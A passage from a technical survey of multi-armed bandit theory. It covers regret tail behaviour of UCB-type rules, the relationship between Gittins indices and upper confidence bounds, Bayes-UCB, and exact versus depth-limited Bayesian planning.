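for x between any small power of n and a fixed share of n. The sign ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio that approaches 1 as n grows, so the result gives the power of x but not the constant in front. A Cauchy distribution has the same kind of tail, which is so heavy that the distribution has no mean. The loss here does have a mean, because it can't exceed n times the largest gap.

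If the probability of a loss greater than x were exactly 1/x, losses between 1,000 and 10,000 would add as much to the average as losses between 10 and 100. But a few hundred simulated runs would probably include none of the larger losses. The standard deviation of the loss grows almost as fast as √n, while the mean grows only like ln n.

### An unlucky start and a long wait

Suppose two success/failure arms have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and the better arm fails on each of its first m pulls. Its KL-UCB score (with c = 0) at round t is then 1 − t^(−1/m), which stays below 0.5 until t = 2^m. The other arm's score is normally above 0.5, so the player doesn't return to the better arm before round 2^m, a threshold that doubles with each further failure.

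The better arm fails ten times in a row with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. The player then doesn't try it again until at least pull 1,024, and has lost about 101 by then. Each additional failure multiplies the probability by 0.4 and doubles the wait. Since 0.4 is 2^(−1.32), the probability of a loss above x falls about as x^(−1.32).

In general, suppose the best arm has mean μ* but its first m rewards average z, below the second-best mean μ₂. UCB then doesn't return to it until ln t reaches about m·kl(z, μ₂). Such a start has probability about exp(−m·kl(z, μ*)), so the probability of a wait as long as x is about x^(−r), where r = kl(z, μ*)/kl(z, μ₂). Large losses are most likely to come from the z with the smallest r. For normal rewards, r is ((μ*−z)/(μ₂−z))², which approaches 1 as z becomes very low, so the tail is 1/x. For success/failure arms, z can't go below 0, so r stays above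 1, but only slightly if the arms' success rates are close. With rates of 0.51 and 0.50, the smallest r is 1.03.

The worse arm rarely causes a large loss by looking too good. To do so, it would have to keep giving unusually high rewards for a fixed share of the horizon, and the probability of this falls exponentially with n. Fan and Glynn prove that, in runs with a large loss, the average rewards of the worse arms are almost certainly close to their true means.

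With more than two arms, the player is much less likely to get stuck on the third-best arm than on the second-best, because both better arms must give low rewards at first. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* extends this result to KL-type rules for much broader classes of rewards. The probability of pulling the i-th best arm more than x times falls at least about as fast as x^(−(i−1)). The exact power is known when rewards can take only finitely many known values, but not for general rewards between 0 and 1.

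### When the model of the rewards is slightly wrong

A tail of 1/x is only just light enough for the average regret to grow like ln n, so a small error in the assumed reward distribution can make the average grow like a power of n. Suppose the player uses KL-UCB for normal rewards with variance σ², but the true variance σ₀² is larger. Bad starts are then more likely than they would be under the assumed variance, and the probability of a loss above x falls only about as x^(−σ²/σ₀²). The average regret therefore grows at least about as fast as n^(1−σ²/σ₀²).

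If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the average regret grows at least about as fast as √n. If the true standard deviation is only 10% higher than assumed, this lower bound falls to about n^0.17. Ignoring constants, n^0.17 doesn't overtake ln n until about 8.5 million pulls, so a small error matters mainly over very long horizons. The same holds for Thompson sampling with normal priors.

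Correlation between successive rewards from the same arm has a similar effect, even if the player uses the correct variance, because bad rewards then tend to come in streaks. In a standard model of normal rewards where each reward has correlation ρ with the arm's previous one, the power of x is at least −(1−ρ)/(1+ρ). A correlation of 1/3 is enough to make the average regret grow almost as fast as √n, or faster.

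Fan and Glynn also calculate this for success/failure arms with long-run success rates of 0.8 and 0.7. With independent rewards, the probability of a loss above x falls about as x^(−1.34). If the better arm instead succeeds with probability 0.85 after a success and 0.6 after a failure, its long-run rate is still 0.8, but the probability falls only about as x^(−0.76). The average regret then grows at least about as fast as n^0.24.

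### Protection from a larger bonus

The simplest remedy is to replace ln t in the KL-UCB score with (1+b)·ln t for some b above 0. For normal rewards, this multiplies the bonus by √(1+b). Fan and Glynn show that the trade-off is then

average pulls of arm i ≈ (1+b)·ln n/kl(μᵢ, μ*), and P(loss > x) falls at least about as fast as x^(−(1+b)).

Setting b = 1 doubles the leading term of the average regret and reduces the probability of a loss proportional to the horizon n from about 1/n to about 1/n². The average regret also stays logarithmic if the true variance is up to 1+b times the assumed one. The increase in average regret is unavoidable because any rule with a tail this light on every problem in the class must pull each worse arm at least as often on average, to leading order, as this rule does.

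UCB1's seemingly wasteful bonus therefore has a benefit that its average regret doesn't show. UCB1 is the version of KL-UCB designed for normal rewards with variance 1, while rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, Fan and Glynn's formula gives a power of about −6.9 for UCB1 and −1.32 for KL-UCB. But in the long run UCB1 pulls the worse arm about 200·ln n times, compared with about 49·ln n times for KL-UCB.

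The player can also let exploration grow as a function g(n) that increases faster than ln n. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) proves that the probability of a large loss then falls faster than any power of the size of the loss. For normal rewards, the probability of a loss proportional to the horizon is at most about exp(−g(n)Δ²/(2σ²)), and no rule with the same average number of pulls of the worse arm can make it smaller.

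### Making large losses exponentially rare

In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) considered a much stronger requirement, that the probability of a loss proportional to n should fall at least as fast as exp(−n^β) for some β above 0. They proved that no rule can meet this requirement if its average regret on every fixed problem grows more slowly than any positive power of n, which rules out UCB1, KL-UCB and Thompson sampling. But they found that a rule that meets it can still have worst-case average regret close to the best possible order, √n.

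Their redesign changes how quickly the bonus shrinks as an arm gets more pulls:

usual bonus: σ·√(η·ln n/Nᵢ)

redesigned bonus: σ·√(η·n·ln n)/Nᵢ

Here σ measures the spread of the rewards and η is a tuning constant. The redesigned bonus is larger than the usual one by a factor of √(n/Nᵢ). When an arm has received 100 of 10,000 pulls, its bonus is ten times the usual one, but the difference disappears as Nᵢ approaches n. The player therefore explores more at the start and less later.

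To see why this works, suppose the best arm has been pulled m times and has a bonus of B. The player neglects it for long only if its average reward falls about B + Δ below its true mean, which for normal rewards happens with probability about exp(−m(B+Δ)²/(2σ²)). With the usual bonus, mB² equals σ²η·ln n for every m, so a few bad early rewards can cause this neglect with probability about n^(−η/2). With the redesigned bonus, mB² is very large when m is small, and mΔ² is large when m is large. Neglect is most likely in between, where B = Δ, but even there its probability is only about exp(−2Δ·√(η·n·ln n)/σ).

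Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that the average regret is at most of order √(n ln n) for any two means between 0 and 1, and that the probability of regret proportional to n falls at least as fast as exp(−c√n). No rule whose worst-case average regret is close to √n can have a higher power of n in this exponent. For K arms, dividing the bonus by √K gives average regret of order √(Kn ln n). When the player doesn't know the horizon, a version of UCB that replaces n with the number of pulls so far has similar guarantees.

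The drawback is higher regret on easy problems. If the success rates are 0.6 and 0.5, σ = 1/2, η = 4, and both arms' averages equal their true means, the two scores are equal after 10,000 pulls when about 2,180 of those pulls have gone to the worse arm. The regret is then 218, compared with 88 for UCB1 in the same calculation. Over a million pulls, the regret is about 3,600, compared with 250 for UCB1. A smaller η helps at short horizons. With η = 0.16, the regret over 10,000 pulls is only 57. The average regret stays of order √(n ln n) for any positive η, although the constant in the guarantee gets worse as η shrinks. Underestimating σ has the same effect as choosing a smaller η, so it doesn't change the growth rate either.

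Simchi-Levi and colleagues tested the rules on two arms with normal rewards, means of 0.8 and 0.2, and a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 5,000 runs had 500 pulls, so always pulling the better arm would earn 400 on average. With σ√η set to 0.1, the usual UCB earned 350 on average and the redesigned one 393. Under the usual bonus, a substantial share of runs earned only about 100, the average from always pulling the worse arm. The redesigned bonus almost eliminated such runs.

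But this comparison favours the redesign, because the largest constant in the experiments was 0.8, while KL-UCB would use about 1.41 for these rewards. At 0.8, the usual UCB earned 390, nearly as much as the best redesigned version. With four arms and the same constant, the usual UCB earned 369, while the redesigned rule without the correction for K earned only 310. The experiments show that the redesign protects a player whose bonus is much too small, but not that it beats a well-tuned UCB.

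### Between logarithmic and square-root regret

A player can also choose a compromise. In *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023) take two targets: average regret of order n^α in the worst case and n^β on each fixed problem, where α is at least 1/2 and β is at most α. Their bonus for a known horizon is the smaller of

η₁·(n/K)^α·√(ln n)/Nᵢ and η₂·√(n^β·ln n/Nᵢ).

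The first expression controls the worst case, and the second controls the regret on a fixed problem. Using these bonuses, the player permanently drops an arm once its average plus its bonus is below another arm's average minus that arm's bonus.

On a fixed problem, the probability of a large loss is then about exp(−c·n^β), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. No rule with the same average regret can do better in general. A player who pulls an apparently worse arm only about n^β times has only that many rewards as evidence against it, and the best arm can produce that many misleading rewards with probability about exp(−c·n^β). In the worst case over all problems, the exponent is the smaller of x/n^(1−α) and n^β, where x is the size of the loss.

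On a fixed problem, knowing the horizon makes large losses rarer. Without it, the best possible exponent for the probability of a loss above x is of order x^β instead of n^β, where n is the number of pulls. With β = 1/2, a million pulls and a loss of 10,000, the exponent is of order 100 without the horizon and 1,000 with it. A player who doesn't know how long the game will last can't explore more at the start to prepare for a long one. Permanently eliminating arms is also unsafe for this player, who might discard the best arm while the bonuses are still small, so Simchi-Levi and colleagues use UCB instead.

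The trade-off is less severe for a player who only needs an arm that is good enough. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) measures losses relative to a chosen threshold instead of the best arm. If some arm meets the threshold, the average loss of its rule, SELECT-LITE, stays bounded however long play continues, and a single light-tailed distribution bounds the loss at every horizon. If no arm meets it, the ordinary average regret still grows more slowly than n.

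## What links the Gittins index to upper confidence bounds

The Gittins index and Lai and Robbins's upper confidence bounds both add a bonus for uncertainty to an arm's estimated mean, and the two bonuses are nearly the same when the discount factor γ is close to 1. Gittins designed his index for a player with a prior and discounted rewards, while Lai and Robbins wanted low regret for fixed means, without a prior.

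Suppose an arm's rewards are normally distributed with a known variance, and the player's belief about the arm's mean is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proved that the Gittins index of this arm is

G = μ + σ·Φ⁻¹(γ) + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

Here Φ⁻¹(γ) is the γ-quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 2.33 for γ = 0.99 and 3.09 for γ = 0.999. A patient player's index is therefore close to the level that the player believes the true mean exceeds with probability only 1−γ. This is an upper confidence bound whose failure probability is one divided by the effective horizon.

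The fair charge makes it plausible that the Gittins index behaves like an upper confidence bound. If the arm's true mean is above the charge, the player can profit from it for about 1/(1−γ) pulls, and has to pay for only a few pulls to find out. A patient player therefore accepts any charge that the true mean has a reasonable chance of exceeding, so the highest acceptable charge must be one that the mean is very unlikely to exceed.

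### The two halves of the proof

Shifting and rescaling the rewards reduces the problem to a belief with μ = 0 and σ = 1. Let θ be the true mean and λ the charge per pull.

For the upper bound, Russo supposes that a single pull reveals θ exactly. The player then continues forever if θ is above λ and otherwise quits, for an expected profit of

−λ + γ/(1−γ) · E[max(θ−λ, 0)].

A player who sees only noisy rewards can't earn more, so the charge that reduces this profit to zero is at least as high as the index. The expectation is at most e^(−λ²/2)/√(2π), and solving for λ gives an upper bound of √(2 ln(1/(1−γ))) plus a vanishing error.

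For the lower bound, the player pulls the arm L times whatever happens, then commits to it forever if the belief mean is above λ and quits if it is below. Russo sets L to the reward variance times (ln(1/(1−γ)))², rounded up. With a reward variance of 1 and γ = 0.999999, L is 191. That is a tiny part of the effective horizon of a million pulls, but it reduces the standard deviation of the belief from 1 to 0.07, so the player learns θ almost exactly. The break-even charge for this plan is again √(2 ln(1/(1−γ))) plus a vanishing error, and the index is at least as high because a better plan may exist. The quantile Φ⁻¹(γ) also has this form, which completes the proof.

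The error goes to zero very slowly. The table compares the quantile with the break-even charge for a player who learns θ from one pull. This charge is an upper bound on any Gittins index for this belief.

| γ | Effective horizon | Upper bound on the index | γ-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.72 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2.44 | 3.09 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 4.12 | 4.75 |

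The quantile is too high in every row, by about 0.6 standard deviations in the last three. Even with an effective horizon of 10¹⁰⁰ pulls, it would be 0.29 too high. The theorem explains why the two rules resemble each other, but calculating the index itself requires a more accurate formula.

### Chang and Lai's expansion

Chang and Lai (1987) had already published such a formula in *Optimal Stopping and Dynamic Allocation*. They replaced the separate pulls with a continuous stream of rewards, a Wiener process, and worked out when a player watching the stream should stop. Russo credits them with discovering the link to upper confidence bounds but considers their analysis too complex for most bandit researchers. By his count on Google Scholar, their paper received one citation in 2018, while the 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins received well over 200.

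Yao (2006), in *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process*, states the expansion explicitly. For rewards with variance 1, let s = σ²/(−ln γ), which is close to σ² times the effective horizon when γ is near 1. When s is large,

G ≈ μ + σ·√(2 ln s − ln ln s − ln 16π).

Suppose the player started from a flat prior, which treats all means as equally plausible, and has pulled the arm N times. Then σ² = 1/N, and s is about the effective horizon divided by N. The logarithm therefore depends on the time available relative to the arm's own number of pulls, as in MOSS. Russo's formula has no such ratio because he keeps the belief fixed while γ approaches 1, which makes ln N negligible next to ln(1/(1−γ)).

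At ordinary horizons, the difference between the expansion and the quantile matters a lot. With γ = 0.999 and ten pulls of the arm, the expansion gives a bonus of 0.61 and the quantile gives 0.98. Even 0.61 is slightly too high. Yao proved that the continuous version always overestimates the index, because it lets the player stop at any moment instead of only between pulls. His approximate correction subtracts 0.583·σ²/√(1+σ²), which lowers the bonus to 0.56 here.

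In the same year, Lai published an upper confidence bound of nearly the same form for a known horizon of n pulls. According to Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, it was the first UCB index policy, but the machine-learning literature long overlooked it. For normal rewards with variance 1, they study the score

average reward + √(2·max{1, ln(n/N)}/N).

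Lai proved that his rule reaches the Lai–Robbins constant on every fixed problem and, under mild conditions on the prior, also approximates the Bayes-optimal policy as n grows. As Kaufmann recounts, Lai showed that the Bayesian regret of every rule grows at least as fast as a constant times (ln n)², and that his rule attains the best constant. The logarithm is squared because regret on a fixed problem with gap Δ between the arms is of order (ln n)/Δ, and averaging 1/Δ over all gaps down to about 1/√n, where the player can no longer tell the arms apart, adds a second factor of ln n.

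Ren and Zhang add a regret bound for finite horizons with explicit constants. For two arms with a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 pulls, the expected regret after the first pull of each arm is at most about 56, compared with 37 for the leading Lai–Robbins term. So a rule that closely resembles an approximate Gittins index has a useful guarantee at fixed means, though nobody has proved one this tight for the index itself.

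### Bayes-UCB

If the index is close to a quantile of the player's belief, a simpler rule is to use the quantile as the score. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier introduced this rule in 2012 as Bayes-UCB. At time t, an arm's score is the quantile of its posterior distribution at level

1 − 1/(t·(ln t)^c),

where c is a tuning constant. The player thus believes that the true mean is above the score with probability 1/(t·(ln t)^c). Russo's quantile is the discounted counterpart, with 1/(1−γ) in place of t·(ln t)^c.

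For success/failure arms with a uniform prior, the Bayes-UCB score is a quantile of a Beta distribution. In an earlier example, an arm had 5 successes in 100 pulls after 10,000 pulls across all arms. With c = 0, its Bayes-UCB score is 0.18, compared with 0.20 under KL-UCB and 0.48 under UCB1.

The similarity to KL-UCB comes from how the posterior's tail shrinks. Kaufmann showed that after N pulls with average reward x, the posterior probability that the mean exceeds some higher value v is e^(−N·kl(x, v)) times a factor between A/N and B·√N, where A and B depend on the prior. The posterior quantile therefore lies between two scores of the KL-UCB type. The lower score is the largest q for which N·kl(x, q) stays under ln(A·t·(ln t)^c/N), and the upper score replaces that limit with ln(B·t·(ln t)^c·√N).

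Since the prior affects only A and B, its influence on these limits stays constant while ln t grows. Kaufmann therefore proved that Bayes-UCB reaches the Lai–Robbins constant under any prior that gives positive density to every possible mean. Her proof covers success/failure rewards, normal rewards with known variance and other one-parameter families. It requires c to be at least 7 and the rule to be changed slightly so that each average stays within a known range. The player can start from a badly wrong prior and still have the lowest possible long-run regret, but the theorem gives no useful bound on how much regret the prior adds in the meantime.

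### Lattimore's bounds with a fixed number of pulls

The same kind of bonus appears without discounting. Lattimore considers the finite-horizon index for an arm with normal rewards of variance 1 and m pulls left. He writes the index as

Gₘ = μ + √(2σ² ln β)

and proves that β is at most m/(ln m)^(3/2) and at least a constant times the smaller of

m/(ln m)^(3/2) and mσ²/(ln(mσ²))^(1/2),

with any logarithm below 1 replaced by 1. For a fixed σ and large m, the first expression is the smaller one, so β is of order m/(ln m)^(3/2). For σ = 1 and m = 1,000, β is at most 55 and the bonus at most 2.83.

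When σ² is small compared with 1/ln m, the second expression applies. It has the same form as Chang and Lai's expansion, with m in place of the effective horizon, because 2 ln(s/√(ln s)) equals 2 ln s − ln ln s.

To prove the upper bound, Lattimore, much like Russo, lets the player act on the true mean, which a real player doesn't know. This player makes all m pulls if the true mean is above the charge, and only the one compulsory pull if it is clearly below. The charge at which this player breaks even can't be lower than the index.

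The lower bound requires a stopping rule that a real player could follow, and the rule used is based on an upper confidence bound. After an initial period, the player quits as soon as the arm's average reward plus a confidence width falls below the charge. If the true mean is at or above the charge, the player reaches the last pull with probability at least 1/2. If the mean is below the charge by x, the player quits after an expected number of pulls of order 1/x², up to a logarithmic factor. The profits on good arms therefore outweigh the losses on bad ones at any charge up to the lower bound.

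The power of 3/2 is important for regret. After one pull of the best arm, the probability that its reward falls short of its mean by more than the bonus is of order 1/(β·√(ln β)), or (ln m)/m. Such a start can reduce the player's total reward by an amount proportional to the horizon, so it adds a term of order ln n to the average regret. A higher power of ln m would make the bonus slightly smaller, and these bad starts alone would then make the regret grow faster than ln n.

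### Regret of the finite-horizon index

Using these bounds, Lattimore proved that a Bayesian index rule has low regret at fixed means. The player starts from a flat prior and pulls each arm once. From then on, an arm with N pulls has a belief with mean equal to its average reward and variance 1/N, and the player pulls the arm with the highest finite-horizon index. For normal rewards with variance 1, the regret satisfies both

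R(n) ≤ C·Σ (ln n/Δᵢ + Δᵢ) and R(n) ≤ C′·(√(Kn ln n) + Σ Δᵢ),

where the sum in the first bound runs over the worse arms, and C and C′ are constants that don't depend on the problem. The growth rates are the same as for UCB1. Since the proof leaves the constants unspecified, the theorem gives no figure for a particular horizon.

The main difficulty is that the Gittins index is lower than an ordinary upper confidence bound, especially near the end of the horizon, so the best arm has less protection against unluckily low rewards. The proof deals with this in four steps.

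1. **Worse arms lose their appeal.** The bonus of an arm with N pulls is at most √(2 ln n/N). After about 32·ln(2Kn²)/Δᵢ² pulls, the index of arm i is less than halfway from its own mean to μ*, unless a confidence bound fails. Such failures have a total probability of at most 1/n.
2. **The best arm keeps a high index in the first half.** At least n/2 pulls remain throughout this period, so the bonus is still substantial. The probability that the best arm's index ever falls below μ* by x or more is at most of order (ln n)/(nx²), up to a further logarithm of nx². As long as the index doesn't fall by half of Δᵢ, arm i gets no more pulls in the first half than step 1 allows.
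3. **An accurate average replaces the bonus in the second half.** By the halfway point, the player must have pulled some good arm many times, because the clearly worse arms have used up only a small share of the pulls. The average of that good arm is now accurate enough to beat the indices of the worse arms without any bonus.
4. **Failures are rare enough.** If the best arm's index does fall too far, the loss is at most of order n times the size of the fall. Averaged over the probabilities in step 2, this adds a term of order ln n divided by the smallest gap.

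The constants in the proof are large. For two arms with a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 pulls, step 1 allows 2,536 pulls of the worse arm, compared with 74 in the Lai–Robbins theorem. Step 4 also shows why the proof doesn't reach the Lai–Robbins constant. The failure probability appears to be of order (ln n)/n, so failures contribute to the leading term. UCB can keep this probability at order 1/n, which makes the contribution from failures negligible.

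The finite-horizon index isn't Bayes-optimal, as the two-pull examples showed, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to the Bayes-optimal policy. For two arms with normal rewards and normal priors, Lattimore closed this gap by showing that whenever the optimal policy pulls arm 1 with m pulls left,

μ₁ + σ₁·√(2c ln m) ≥ the finite-horizon index of arm 2,

for some constant c. The optimal player therefore never chooses an arm whose upper confidence bound, with a suitably large bonus, is below the other arm's index.

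To prove this, he compares the optimal policy with one that plays arm 2 until its index falls below its initial value, then plays optimally. If arm 2's index were too high, this alternative would earn more than the optimal policy, which is impossible. The four-step regret argument then also works for the Bayes-optimal policy, with the same growth rates. The result covers only two arms.

### Where the rules part

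Near the end of a fixed horizon, the bonus in the finite-horizon index shrinks to zero, while under UCB1 the bonus of an arm that the player isn't pulling keeps growing with ln t until the last pull. The table shows both bonuses for an arm pulled 100 times so far in a game of 10,000 pulls, with a flat prior and a reward variance of 1. The index column uses Lattimore's approximation, which sets the unknown constant in his lower bound to 1/4 because that value fits the computed indices well.

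| Pulls left | UCB1 | Bayes-UCB (c = 0) | Finite-horizon index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0 |

The exact index stays slightly above the mean until the last pull, but the approximation rounds the bonus down to zero with 100 pulls left. The bonuses of UCB1 and Bayes-UCB don't decline this way because they depend on how much time has passed instead of how much remains.

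Unlike a quantile of the belief, the index also depends on how informative the next rewards will be. Yao proved that the index never rises when the rewards become noisier and the belief stays the same. He argued that a player with precise rewards could always imitate a player with noisy ones by adding random noise, so precise rewards can't be worth less.

For example, let γ = 0.99 and suppose the player has the same belief about two arms, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One pull of the first arm reveals its true mean, while rewards from the second have a standard deviation of 100. The first arm's index is 1.72. The second arm's is below 0.071, because learning its mean would take about 10,000 pulls and the effective horizon is only 100. The quantile is 2.33 for both arms. Russo warns that UCB rules can explore wastefully in such cases, where the noise is large relative to the horizon.

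The quantile also gives a much larger bonus than the Gittins index when an arm has many pulls, even if the noise is moderate. With γ = 0.99, a reward variance of 1 and 100 pulls, the quantile's bonus is 0.23, while the index's is below 0.071. After 1,000 pulls, the quantile's bonus is 0.074 and the index's is about 0.0065. Once the number of pulls N far exceeds the effective horizon, the index's bonus falls like 1/N, while the quantile's falls like 1/√N.

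This limits how far Russo's theorem applies to a whole game, because the theorem holds the belief fixed and the belief changes with every pull. Russo suggests that a version whose error bound holds for many beliefs at once could lead to regret bounds, but leaves this open.

### Other rewards and wrong priors

Most of these results assume normal rewards. Chang and Lai's asymptotically optimal rules for discounted rewards also cover exponential families, which include success/failure arms, but Russo leaves open whether his simple equivalence extends to them. For a finite horizon, Kaufmann uses approximations by Burnetas and Katehakis to argue that, with m pulls left and m large, the index is close to the largest q for which

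N·kl(average, q) ≤ ln(m/N).

This is KL-UCB with ln t replaced by ln(m/N). Deriving a regret theorem from it for success/failure arms would require bounds on the index as precise as those for normal rewards, and Lattimore expects his method would work with such bounds. In Kaufmann's paper, it was still a conjecture, even for normal rewards, that the finite-horizon index reaches the Lai–Robbins constant. In 2025, Scully and Terenin still listed regret bounds for Gittins policies as an open problem and described the work of Lattimore and of Farias and Gutin as initial steps.

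Much less is known about wrong priors. Lattimore proved that, for any normal priors with positive variance, the regret of the finite-horizon index rule is eventually of order ln n on each fixed problem, where n is the horizon. The player must know each horizon in advance, and the theorem doesn't say how large n must be before a bad prior has little effect. He expects any finite-time result to be largely negative, because a rule with unusually low regret when one particular arm is best must have much higher regret when another arm is. A bandit player with a poor prior may avoid the arm whose rewards would correct it, whereas someone who only predicts can correct a poor prior quickly because the data arrive whatever they believe.

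It is also unclear how to use the finite-horizon index when the player doesn't know the horizon n, since the index of a normal arm grows without limit as n increases. One could put a prior on n. A constant chance of ending after each pull gives the ordinary Gittins index, but Lattimore thinks regret guarantees at all horizons are unlikely for that index. A prior with a heavier tail, such as a power law, would be more natural, but he considers it much harder to analyse.

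## Planning to a fixed depth with an approximate value function

A player using the Gittins index or upper confidence bounds does not need to plan over the joint belief state of all the arms. A player can also plan over that state directly, looking ahead to the end of a small problem or a limited number of pulls in a large one.

### Solving the whole problem

With two success/failure arms, each pull has four possible outcomes: a success or a failure on either arm. 100 pulls therefore have 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible histories. But the order of the results doesn't affect a Beta belief, so all histories with the same four counts of successes and failures lead to the same belief state. The number of belief states reachable within n pulls is C(n+4, 4), the number of ways to choose 4 items from n+4. For n = 100, that is 4,598,126. For K arms the formula is C(n+2K, 2K), which for 100 pulls gives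 about 1.7 billion with three arms and 3 × 10²² with ten.

In 2019 Jacko solved two-arm problems of up to 4,440 pulls exactly on a computer with 32 GB of memory. The largest problem that earlier papers had reported as feasible on an ordinary computer had 240 pulls. Many researchers think that even the two-arm problem is too big to solve exactly, and Jacko lists this as the first of several myths about bandits. He quotes a textbook that calls the Bayes-optimal policy "hopelessly intractable" even in fairly simple settings, and a 2017 paper, which he co-wrote, that put the limit for the world's most powerful supercomputer at about 3,500 patients.

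His program found the best first pull in 2.8 seconds for a horizon of 300 pulls. Programs his colleagues and students wrote for their own use took 3 to 13 minutes. His took a few minutes for about 1,000 pulls, a few hours for 2,000 and a few days for 4,000. These times fit the formula, since doubling n multiplies the number of belief states by about 16. A player who wants only the next pull can save memory by discarding the values for m−1 pulls left as soon as those for m pulls left are ready. Storing the best arm for every belief state limits the same computer to 1,440 pulls, or about 180 billion states.

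With two arms, a finite-horizon index depends on three numbers (the arm's two counts and the pulls left) and the exact solution depends on four, so the computational saving is limited. Jacko therefore recommends index rules on computational grounds only for horizons of around 1,000 pulls or more, and only if the player needs the whole table.

Exact planning does become impractical with more arms, as is commonly believed. Jacko's largest problem has about 16 trillion belief states. That many states would cover only about 470 pulls with three arms and fewer than 30 with ten.

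### Stopping after d pulls

A player who can't plan to the end can plan d pulls ahead and estimate the rest. They work out every belief state they could reach within d pulls and assign each state reached after exactly d pulls a terminal value U, an estimate of all the discounted reward still to come. Then they work backwards with the discounted Bellman equation, starting from U instead of 0. This gives the current belief state s a value of W_d(s).

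The player pulls the arm that achieves this value, updates the belief with the result, and plans another d pulls ahead. Each search covers C(d+2K, 2K) belief states regardless of the game's length, or 1,001 states for two arms and d = 10.

The idea is almost as old as the exact method. Jacko recounts that in 1962 Gluss studied two unknown arms with a plan that stopped at a fixed depth, after which the player would always pull the arm that looked better. Two years later Steck programmed this kind of calculation on a UNIVAC 1105 with 54 kB of memory, for a depth of 25 and γ = 0.95. At that γ, rewards after the 25th pull carry 28% of the total discounted weight, so the terminal value matters a good deal.

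### How much the cut-off can cost

Suppose U differs from the true value function by at most ε in every belief state. Three steps then give a simple upper bound on the loss from planning only d pulls ahead.

1. **Each backup shrinks the error.** If several numbers are each wrong by at most ε, so is their average, and so is the largest of them. The Bellman equation then multiplies future values by γ. After d steps, the player's score for each arm is therefore wrong by at most γ^d·ε.
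2. **One decision loses at most twice that.** In the worst case the score of the best arm is too low by γ^d·ε and that of another arm is too high by the same amount. The player may then pull an arm whose true value is up to 2γ^d·ε below the best.
3. **The losses add up.** The player can make such a mistake at every pull, but a loss t pulls from now counts only γ^t times its size, and these weights add up to 1/(1−γ).

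The expected discounted reward is therefore at most

2γ^d·ε/(1−γ)

below the optimum. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, prove the third step in general. They compare the player with one who makes the same choices for some number of pulls and plays optimally afterwards, then let that number grow.

With γ = 0.9, the discounted total lies between 0 and 10, so a player with no idea of the value can set the terminal value U to 5 everywhere and be wrong by at most 5. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, they must then plan 66 pulls ahead. If the error in U is at most 0.5, a tenth as large, 44 pulls are enough. For two arms, this reduces the search from about 917,000 belief states to 195,000. For ten arms, it reduces the search from 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states to 2 × 10¹⁶, which is still too many to search.

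Without discounting, depth helps much less. If m pulls remain, the same argument gives a bound of 2ε·(m−d), because only the last d decisions are sure to be correct. With 100 pulls left, d = 10 and ε = 0.5, the bound is 90, close to the maximum of 100 that the player can earn.

### Why the bound is often pessimistic

Adding the same number to every terminal value raises every arm's score equally, so only differences between the errors at different belief states can mislead the player. A player who sets U = 0 therefore pulls the same arms as one who sets U = 5. Yet the formula gives a depth of 73 for U = 0 and 66 for U = 5, because U = 0 can be wrong by 10.

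The bound also assumes that the errors always favour the wrong arm. In practice, the player averages over many belief states at the edge of the lookahead, where some errors are positive and some negative. If one arm's true value exceeds the others' by more than 2γ^d·ε, the player chooses it whatever the errors are.

The third step of the proof is also loose because it allows a full loss at every pull. If the player follows each d-pull plan to its end before making a new one, a loss of 2γ^d·ε can occur only once per plan, and the bound becomes 2γ^d·ε/(1−γ^d). The required depths fall from 66 to 44 and from 44 to 23. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on planning with learned models, quotes a bound with this smaller factor, plus terms for errors in the model and in the search.

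*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a more general reason to expect a smaller loss than the bound allows. It interprets lookahead as a step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation. The step starts from the terminal value and ends at the value of the resulting policy. Newton's method replaces a nonlinear equation with its tangent at the current guess and solves that. Close to the solution, the error after a step is typically proportional to the square of the error before it, so halving ε would cut the loss to about a quarter, whereas the bound would only fall by half.

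### Choosing the terminal value

The simplest terminal value is the expected reward if the player stops learning at the depth limit and pulls the arm with the highest current mean from then on. This is U = (highest mean)/(1−γ) with discounting, or the highest mean times the number of pulls left in a game with a fixed horizon. It is too low because a real player would go on learning.

The estimate W_d is exactly what the player would earn on average by following the d-pull plan and then committing to one arm. Replanning after each pull does at least as well, so the player is guaranteed at least W_d on average. W_d never falls as d increases, so a deeper search never lowers this guarantee. This holds because one more backup never reduces the estimate. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call a similar condition "h-greedy consistency"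 and show that it gives a lower bound on what the lookahead policy earns.

At the other extreme, the player could assume that they will learn every mean exactly when they reach the edge. The terminal value is then the expected highest mean divided by 1−γ, which is too high. With γ = 0.9 and uniform priors, the two estimates are 5 and 6.67 for two untried arms, and 5 and 9.09 for ten. The true value lies between them, so the midpoint is wrong by at most 0.83 for two arms and 2.05 for ten.

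The higher estimate discourages exploration. It assumes the player will learn everything at the edge, so learning something earlier helps only if the player can use it within the next d pulls. Whichever arm the player chooses, a pull leaves the expected value of this estimate unchanged. The player therefore acts as if the game ended after d pulls, and with d = 1 they are greedy.

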